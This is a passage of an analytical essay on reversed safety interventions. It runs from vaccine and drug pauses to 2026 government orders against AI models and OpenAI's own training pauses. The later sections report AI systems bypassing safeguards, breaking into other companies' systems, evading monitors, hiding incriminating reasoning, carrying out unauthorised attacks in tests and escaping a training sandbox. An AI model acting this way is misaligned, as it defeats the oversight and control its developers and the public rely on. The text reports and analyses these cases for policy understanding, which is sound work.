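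One American estimate conflicts with the rest. *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* treats vaccination like the spread of a new technology, projects how it would have continued without the pause, and attributes a significant decrease in vaccinations to the pause. But vaccinations were bound to slow once the most eager people had been vaccinated, and the size of the estimated effect depends on how soon the model projects that slowdown.

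In Europe the doubts did spread, though perhaps not for long. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) compared 35,390 unvaccinated people across 28 countries and found that hesitancy rose by about 7 percentage points more where governments had suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. In what appears to be much the same survey, *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) found that hesitancy rose by 4 points in the week after the suspensions, but that the rise then faded. It came almost entirely from people with low trust in science.

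Jain and Lorgelly followed vaccinations into early May and found that coverage in countries that had paused was half a point lower for first doses of any COVID-19 vaccine and 1.5 points lower for full vaccination. Both differences could be due to chance. The suspensions could explain these results if they caused a brief scare that passed before most people could get vaccinated.

**Trust in the authorities.** The American pause seems to have improved more people's opinion of the safety system than it damaged. Salmon and colleagues found that 34% of respondents said the information increased their trust in vaccine safety monitoring and 40% said it made no difference, which leaves about a quarter who trusted it less. The answers depended heavily on what people already thought of the CDC:

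| Effect on trust in safety monitoring | People who trusted the CDC | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Increased it | 47% | 19% |
| Reduced it | 13% | 52% |

Each group took the same event as evidence for what it already believed. This can be reasonable in Bayesian terms, since someone who thinks the agency is honest sees a check that worked, while someone who thinks it is reckless sees an admission that it approved a dangerous vaccine. However, these are people's own reports of how their trust changed, and they come from the roughly 5% of web users who agreed to take part.

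European results are milder. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, surveyed Dutch people shortly before the suspension and shortly after vaccinations resumed. Trust in the government's vaccination campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, while willingness to be vaccinated didn't change significantly. Agosti and colleagues found that trust in governments, the EU, drug companies and health systems fell until a few days before the suspensions, then flattened or rose slightly, which suggests that the suspensions didn't cause the decline.

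People can therefore lose trust in a product while keeping most of their trust in its regulator. None of these surveys measured whether people would trust the next pause. The experience did not deter the FDA from restricting the Johnson & Johnson vaccine again. In May 2022, it cited the same risk of blood clots and limited the vaccine largely to adults who could not or would not take a different COVID-19 vaccine.

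### Two American reversals in 2025

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. By July 2025, three patients treated with gene therapies from its maker, Sarepta, had died of acute liver failure, two after receiving Elevidys and one after an experimental treatment for another form of muscular dystrophy. On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, and the company refused, according to the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025). Sarepta paused shipments the following week, saying it had done so "at the suggestion of FDA" (Horak, 2025, *Elevidys shipments for ambulatory DMD patients to resume*).

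On July 28, ten days after asking Sarepta to pause shipments of Elevidys, the FDA recommended that they resume for patients who could walk. It had concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* called the change a "head-scratcher" because the announcement didn't address the three deaths that had led to the pause.

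The FDA's position was more consistent than it sounds. The three patients with liver failure had been unable to walk, and the hold remained in place for patients like them. If the boy's death was the main evidence of danger to patients who could walk, finding that the treatment hadn't caused it was a good reason to resume treating them. But the agency had asked for a halt to every shipment, and it didn't explain why the liver failures justified that on July 18 but not on July 28. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Removes Voluntary Hold on Ambulatory Patients Taking Elevidys* (2025) gave the boy's death as the reason for the hold, which made it look as if the reason had simply been disproved.

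The FDA was certainly under pressure. Families wanted the treatment, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, left the day after the reversal. News reports linked his departure to anger over Elevidys and to attacks by the political activist Laura Loomer. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that the agency yielded, but doesn't prove it. In November 2025 the FDA limited the drug's approval to patients who could walk and added its most serious kind of warning about liver failure, so the restriction for the patients at greatest known risk remained after the dispute.

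Prasad returned within two weeks, before a second reversal. This one involved Ixchiq, a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, and some recipients had developed an illness like the disease. On May 9, 2025, the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over. On August 6, while the centre had an acting director, the FDA lifted the pause, narrowed the approved use and strengthened the warnings. On August 22, it suspended the vaccine's licence (FDA, 2025).

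The stated reason for the suspension was new evidence. Prasad explains in *Suspension of Biologics License 1909* that the August 6 decision used reports received up to July 16, and that a new search on August 15 found four more serious cases. All four were outside the United States, and three were in people aged 70 or over, whose risk the agency already knew about. Prasad put most weight on the fourth, a man of 55 with symptoms of meningitis or encephalitis, as confirmation that younger adults were also in danger. There had already been six serious reports in people under 65.

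Four cases added to 28 are weak grounds for going from "use with warnings" to "not safe", but most of the argument against the vaccine predated those four. When the FDA lifted the pause, it already had its analysts' July estimates of the vaccine's effects on travellers to an outbreak like that year's on the French island of La Réunion. For every 100,000 people aged 65 or over who stayed six months, the analysts expected the vaccine to prevent 220 hospital admissions and cause 250 serious adverse events. For younger people, they expected it to prevent 41 admissions and cause 485 serious adverse events.

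The analysis also depends on a disputable number. Prasad counted seven serious reports among an estimated 32,949 doses given to people under 65, or about 21 per 100,000, far below 485. At the lower rate, the vaccine would prevent more hospital admissions on a six-month trip than it caused serious events. Voluntary reports usually miss cases, as Prasad points out, so the true rate is probably higher, but nobody outside the agency could easily estimate by how much. The change of director looks at least as important as the four new cases. According to ContagionLive (2025), the EMA had decided in July to lift its own restriction on older people, and Valneva, the manufacturer, kept selling the vaccine in other countries.

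Together the two cases count against the idea that an agency becomes slow to act after its intervention is criticised. On August 21, less than four weeks after the Elevidys reversal, the FDA asked Valneva to voluntarily stop distributing Ixchiq. When the company didn't commit to stopping, the agency suspended the licence the next day, whereas it had argued with Sarepta for days. However, Ixchiq was easier to suspend, because only about 23,000 doses had been given in the United States and no families depended on it.

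The Ixchiq case surely made an FDA all-clear less valuable, since a travel clinic that resumed vaccinating older customers on August 6 had to stop 16 days later. Nobody appears to have measured whether either episode changed what doctors, patients or companies believe about the agency.

### What went with lost confidence

| Product | Reason for lifting | The product afterwards | Trust in the intervener |
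|---|---|---|---|
| Fonterra whey | Danger disproved | Exports still lower after a year | Not measured |
| Natalizumab | Known risk accepted, with monitoring | Sales recovered | Not measured |
| Alosetron | Known risk accepted, with restrictions | Much less used, partly by design | Not measured |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | Benefits judged greater than risk | Little used, whether or not a country had paused | Slight fall in the Netherlands |
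| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Benefits judged greater than risk | Use collapsed, confidence partly recovered | Rose for more people than it fell |
| Elevidys | One death judged unrelated | Limited to patients who can walk | Not measured |
| Ixchiq | New warnings judged sufficient | US licence suspended 16 days later | Not measured |

Neither the reason for lifting an intervention nor the length of the interruption predicts how the product fared afterwards. Exports of the whey suffered even though tests had cleared it completely, while natalizumab sold well after its return despite carrying a risk of fatal brain infection. Natalizumab had been off the market for more than fifteen months, whereas a ten-day interruption was enough to hurt the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

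Whether people had an alternative is a better guide to whether they returned to a product. Americans could take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, and food companies could buy whey elsewhere, so even a small remaining doubt was reason enough to switch. Many people with multiple sclerosis had no equally effective treatment to switch to. When a product is easy to avoid, an all-clear has to remove nearly all doubt to bring people back. This is only a plausible pattern, because the seven products differ in so many other ways.

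In both America and Europe, whether a pause reassured or alarmed people depended largely on what they already thought of the CDC or of science. A regulator therefore has little reason to leave a suspect product on sale for fear of looking foolish later, because the people most likely to hold the pause against it are mostly those who already distrusted it.

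## Government orders that took AI models offline and were lifted

In June 2026 the US government forced a widely used AI model off the market and let it return less than three weeks later. Drug regulators usually make such decisions under published rules about evidence and appeals. The United States had no such rules for AI models, and the Commerce Department used its power over exports instead.

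### Nineteen days offline

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable's safeguards therefore included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and block dangerous ones. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately made them oversensitive, so they would miss few harmful requests but block many harmless ones.

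Within days, researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of these safeguards, and Amazon told the administration. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an anonymous White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

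The order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday, June 12, in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

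Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to a US official who spoke to Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and several agencies joined the technical talks. On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos stayed limited to approved organisations, as it had been before the order.

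Lutnick gave the terms in his June 30 letter, which Sobhan (2026) describes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

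### False alarm, repair or feud

Anthropic said from the first evening that the government had misunderstood. It later gave the task behind Amazon's most serious result to eight other models, including a cheap one of its own and a Chinese one, and all eight could do it. If Anthropic is right, attackers could already get elsewhere whatever Fable gave them.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but many outside specialists agreed with it. Anthropic gave research on the bypass to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on an international export-control agreement, and she concluded that it showed only ordinary defensive work. On June 15 she and dozens of others published an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". They argued that rival models could do the same things, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable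 5 presents a unique threat*.

These tests show that the reported result added little danger, but they do not show that Fable was safe. If someone can get a powerful model to perform an easy forbidden task, the same gap in its safeguards might also allow more dangerous ones. Anthropic answered that this gap allowed only borderline tasks, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but outsiders have been able to examine far less of the government's evidence than of Anthropic's.

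Officials say that the danger was real and that Anthropic fixed it. In their account, the company came to Washington wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, but two agencies judged its first changes inadequate. These were the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Lutnick's announcement, quoted by Miller, referred to the risks "now presented" by the two models, which implies that the risks had changed since June 12.

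Anthropic introduced a new classifier, but that does not prove the old one was dangerous. The company had good reason to fix even a trivial flaw if doing so would get its main product back on sale. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency recall, though strong safeguards can still have a weak spot.

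Others suspected a political feud. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some AI models may need export restrictions, said the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives. The Commerce Department did not restrict OpenAI's comparable security model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

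Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6, reportedly over similar security concerns. This is the best evidence that the order to Anthropic was not purely the result of a feud, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the president. Its co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Donald Trump in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Hostility may still explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, but Anthropic's reluctance to withdraw Fable when officials first asked may also explain it.

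More than one of these accounts can be true. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have overreacted to a weak finding, and the company may then have improved safeguards that were already good. The government never conceded that the danger was imaginary. It also does not seem to have surrendered, because it obtained promises in return for lifting the order. Most of those promises concerned Anthropic's future conduct and had little to do with the flaw that Amazon found, which makes the reversal look partly like a bargain.

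### How companies responded

If reversing an order encourages defiance, AI companies should have become less cooperative after the June 30 reversal. The first relevant release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came four days too early to test this. On June 26, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners instead of the public, after telling the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the process was not optimal. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic.

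The order against Fable very probably influenced OpenAI's decision to limit its own release. But the controls on Fable were still in force on June 26, so that decision shows the effect of the order, not of its reversal. The evidence from after the reversal is weaker. OpenAI kept to the limited release for eight days after the government lifted the controls on Fable, and launched its model widely only after the administration gave its approval, which news reports dated to July 8. If OpenAI had concluded that the government was bluffing, it might have moved sooner, though it had little to gain from a fight when approval seemed close.

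In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the standard behind the order, if applied to everyone, would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers. But GPT-5.6 was approved quickly and released only about twelve days late. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied a looser standard to OpenAI or the standard was never as strict as Anthropic feared.

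Anthropic became more cooperative. It promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own engineers on hand during the tests. It also promised computing power for government research and quick notice of any significant bypass of the safeguards. Some of this extended existing practice, since the company had worked with federal testers for nearly two years. But Anthropic would probably not have volunteered more if it had just learned that resistance works.

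Other companies could learn from the events of June that refusing a request might bring a shutdown the same day, and that cooperating would end it. The second lesson matters as much as the first, for the reason Schelling gave about assurances. If the controls had stayed in place after Anthropic made the changes officials wanted, OpenAI would have had less reason to cooperate. On this view, lifting the order made the government's later requests more effective.

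Kessler drew a similar conclusion, though only about the threat. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". He was defending his agency's budget, so his confidence alone is weak evidence, but the government's behaviour that summer was consistent with it. By mid-July the administration was deciding which organisations could have early access to the most advanced models, which companies had previously decided themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

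That denial was hard to believe by then. On June 2, ten days before the Fable order, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government and expressly stated that it was not to be read as a licensing requirement. Critics with different politics concluded that he had created one anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress called it licensing in all but name. The government had made its threats more believable, but people now had less reason to trust its assurance that the system was voluntary.

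### What the order may have cost

Companies can obey a government whose warnings they don't believe. Security specialists were best placed to judge the June warning, and most of those who spoke publicly thought it was mistaken. They were not a random sample, because people who agreed with the government had less reason to sign a letter. Even so, these specialists will probably be more skeptical of the next warning if officials don't publish evidence for it, and a company that wants to resist can quote the letter.

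The order may also have made people more reluctant to report problems. Amazon told the government about a flaw, and within days the government shut down the main product of a company Amazon had invested in. The next firm to find such a flaw might tell only the developer. The Atlantic Council similarly warns that developers may stop sharing test results with CAISI if those results can lead to an order against them. So far this is only a plausible fear. Anthropic responded to the episode by inviting outside researchers to submit bypasses and setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

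Foreign governments learned that an American official could switch off a service their citizens used. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Restoring access did not remove that worry, because Lutnick had kept the right to cut it off again. Some buyers who could get whey elsewhere did not return to Fonterra, and if Europeans similarly move to other models, later American orders will affect fewer people.

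### A scale for rating bypasses

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to say how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale that rates each bypass on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with existing tools | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
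| Breadth | It works on one narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Ease of discovery | It takes specialist knowledge to find | Anyone can find it online |

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0, "informational", to 4, "critical", with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but cannot lower it. Under Anthropic's draft, if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets a 0 overall.

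By Anthropic's account of the June finding, other models could match everything in Amazon's report. On that account, the bypass that led to the shutdown added no capability, and the scale would have given it the lowest rating. Officials might fairly object that the company targeted by the last order is helping to write the test for the next one.

The scale also has a less obvious weakness because it measures a bypass against whatever else is available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let an AI model find the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. That is reasonable for an old flaw with a known remedy. However, a bypass that unlocked a dangerous ability in one model would also score low once several rivals offered that ability freely, even if attackers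 were using it every day. A government worried about the total danger may want to intervene anyway, perhaps against all of those models at once.

Even an imperfect scale would make a reversal easier to interpret. If officials had published a score with the June order, specialists could have disputed it criterion by criterion. When the government lifted the order on June 30, everyone could have seen whether it had lowered its estimate of the danger, credited the new classifier, or acted for some other reason.

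### The federal review since then

The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing new models at the start of August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that mainly large companies had seen it. A smaller developer therefore could not tell what would lead to an order like the one against Fable, or what would end it.

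Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The government responded with a voluntary accord instead of an order. Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed it on September 29, and the companies promised to work with independent auditors and to prevent their systems from hacking. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord as an instruction to the industry to press ahead and police itself.

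In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

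On December 3, the leaders of Trump's AI task force and the companies set the first deadlines under the accord, which remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

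The government reacted more mildly to actual break-ins than it had to a disputed bypass. The criticism in June may have made officials slower to intervene, as the criticism over H1N1 may have done at the WHO, but there are other good explanations. The companies had disclosed these incidents themselves and were already cooperating, so a threat may have been unnecessary. An export licence would also have been an odd remedy for an AI agent that misbehaves inside its developer's own tests. And the president wanted the industry's help with data centres a few weeks before the midterm elections. No official is on record as holding back because of the Fable affair, and the task force's language in October was firm.

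On balance, the Fable order seems to have strengthened the government's hold over AI releases, at least for the rest of 2026, even though it was lifted. Companies appear to have complied because they feared another order and wanted good relations with Washington. They could have had both motives without believing the June warning was correct. Because Anthropic obeyed and negotiated, the episode did not establish whether a court would let the Commerce Department use export controls to close a public service.

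### Italy's ChatGPT order and the Grok blocks

Earlier orders against chatbots were easier to interpret, because regulators gave clearer reasons for imposing and lifting them. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It cited a data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of any age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the regulator published requirements with deadlines. The service returned on April 28, after OpenAI added privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and a question about users' ages. OpenAI still had to complete some of the required work, including a stronger age check.

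The Italian authority continued to act against AI companies after lifting its order. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over the same investigation, and in January 2025 it ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose makers had given unsatisfactory answers about their use of personal data. They had told the regulator that European law did not apply to them, so the ChatGPT precedent had not persuaded every company to cooperate. But they were disputing the regulator's jurisdiction, and there is no sign that they doubted its willingness to act.

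In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later that month after the company agreed to new safeguards. Indonesia did the same on February 1 after receiving a written list of the company's measures, but warned that it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

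Hardly anyone could call the Grok blocks a false alarm, because the images were already circulating, so lifting the blocks gave the public little reason to doubt the next warning. It was still unclear whether the three governments would notice if the safeguards failed, and act again. Indonesia's condition was easier to check than most of Anthropic's promises to Lutnick. Anyone with an account could test whether Grok still produced such images, whereas only the government and Anthropic can know whether the company is cooperating on future models.

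## Pauses and withheld releases that AI laboratories later ended

An AI company that pauses its training or withholds a model is restricting itself, so it can reverse the decision whenever it likes, and it usually loses money until it does. Outsiders seldom see the evidence behind the decision or its reversal, so they have to judge the company's resolve from what it publishes and how much money it seems to have lost.

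### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text in fluent English. It published only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. Many news outlets nevertheless reported in headlines that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity.

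OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model on November 5. Meanwhile, it let outside researchers study the versions it was holding back. A team at Cornell University found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

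In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full-size model, which they said anyone could reproduce with about $50,000 of computing. A determined propagandist could have used the copy for more than two months, but no wave of misuse followed. This makes it less likely that withholding the model had prevented misuse, and it is moderate evidence that OpenAI had overestimated the danger, at least for a model that wrote no better than GPT-2. The Middlebury result still suggests that some of the danger was real. OpenAI accepted the remaining risk when holding back the model protected very little.

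For years afterwards, sceptics brought up GPT-2 when a laboratory called a new model dangerous. This resembles a cry-wolf effect, though nobody seems to have measured it, and OpenAI had never claimed to be sure that GPT-2 was dangerous. OpenAI still restricted its next model, GPT-3, which it offered in 2020 only through an online service that it could monitor. It also charged for that service, so safety was not its only reason for the restriction.

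### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days the board agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

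Much of the evidence suggests that Altman's dismissal was not a safety intervention, although many people took it for one. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, said that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

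Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a different account that May. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell how well those processes worked. If she is right, the dispute over candour was partly about safety, because a board can't stop a dangerous project it doesn't know about. But no dangerous model or test result triggered the dismissal, and it didn't restrict any product. The dismissal was closer to an attempt to preserve the board's ability to intervene than to a safety intervention itself.

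The board kept its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but people no longer believed that a dismissal would last. Employees had learned that they could undo one in less than a week by threatening to leave together, and investors had learned that the employees were willing to try. The directors had made the reversal easier by refusing to explain their decision in detail. Staff who might have sided with them had nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman or the value of their shares, which many were about to sell in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

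Press would say that the employees' power decided the matter and that the board's reputation had little to do with it. That seems right for November 2023, since any board, even one with new and firmer directors, would have struggled to run a company with no staff. No OpenAI board is known to have tried to remove Altman since, so the damage to the board's resolve remains untested.

### Eight decisions in five months

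In 2026 OpenAI stopped and restarted its own work several times. The main decisions were:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What became of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| By July | Paused an internal model, then restored limited access | Largely fixed, with minor failures accepted |
| July to August | Paused some training for two weeks | Fixed, by OpenAI's account |
| August 7 | Slowed work on a model called Astra over its possible hacking ability | Confirmed on September 1 |
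| August 28 | Restarted its largest training run | Fixed, by OpenAI's account |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Reduced by safeguards, with the rest accepted |
| Late September | Halted training again, until October 1 | Partly fixed, since outsiders later found more weaknesses |
| September 28 | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not yet fixed, so the model stayed unreleased |
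| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | Apparently reduced, with the rest accepted |

OpenAI never said that any of these dangers had turned out to be imaginary, so there is little basis for a cry-wolf effect. But OpenAI may not have fixed the problems it said it had fixed.

The first case involved a model that could work on a problem for long periods without supervision. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring and found that it took unauthorised actions that earlier tests had not revealed. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the company stopped access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new controls caught far more of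 the unauthorised actions, and the company considered the ones they missed minor. OpenAI described all this in July, several weeks after it had restored limited access.

OpenAI gave a reasonably specific account of this repair, but outsiders learned of the pause and the repair together, after both were over.

In July OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and let each run resume only after checking it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased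 model that had played a key role in the break-in.

In August 2026, Fortune described this as the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18, after it had ended, and did not reply when Shepparton News asked for its start date. Nobody outside the company could therefore have checked during the pause whether it held. The pause is some evidence that OpenAI took the break-in seriously, but poor evidence of how the company would behave if customers and investors were pressing it to end a pause.

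### Astra and the Critical threshold

The decision of August 7 was easier to follow, because OpenAI had published the trigger in advance. Its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, defines "Critical" hacking ability. The model must be able, without human help, to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. The next day, it announced this conclusion and a pause on any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

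OpenAI therefore acted before it knew whether the danger was real, as Sencer did in 1976, but it avoided the mistake that Neustadt and Fineberg criticised, which was committing to everything at once. It restricted the riskiest work, continued testing, and left the decision about release until later. OpenAI had also said from the beginning that it would eventually release Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported, so people had little reason to see the later release as a broken promise.

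The pause was partial throughout. On August 18, a significant number of projects involving Astra were still waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it experimented on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted that run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

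On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Expert testers had seen it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into a working attack. OpenAI released the model to the public two days after the announcement.

OpenAI lifted its restrictions just as it became certain that Astra was as capable as it had feared. It said it had also learned in those four weeks that its safeguards were good enough. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. OpenAI also had other safeguards for requests the model failed to refuse, and at first it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

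OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. The company judged this acceptable because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

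On September 28 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in its simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so the result may overstate what it would do elsewhere. The institute's tests also used different tasks from OpenAI's and can't be compared with them directly. Still, the report gave anyone who had accepted OpenAI's assurance in early September a reason to be more careful with the next one.

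### The second halt and a cancelled model

On September 20, three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and briefly reached the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a kill switch also failed. That failure affects the credibility of a company's promise to stop, because the company can't keep the promise if the switch doesn't work.

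On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites during the summer. Within hours, it announced that it had halted training of its latest models. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Unlike the summer pause, this one was public while it was in effect.

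OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL. OpenAI had made resuming conditional on its own confidence, so for three weeks outsiders could not tell whether it had met that condition, or even whether it thought it had.

OpenAI made substantial repairs, including cutting off internet access for the training of its leading models. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new barriers and lists the kinds of weakness they found. But the day before that account came out, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Finding them is a good sign for the process,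 but it also means that OpenAI had been training for three weeks behind barriers with weaknesses that its own staff had apparently not found.

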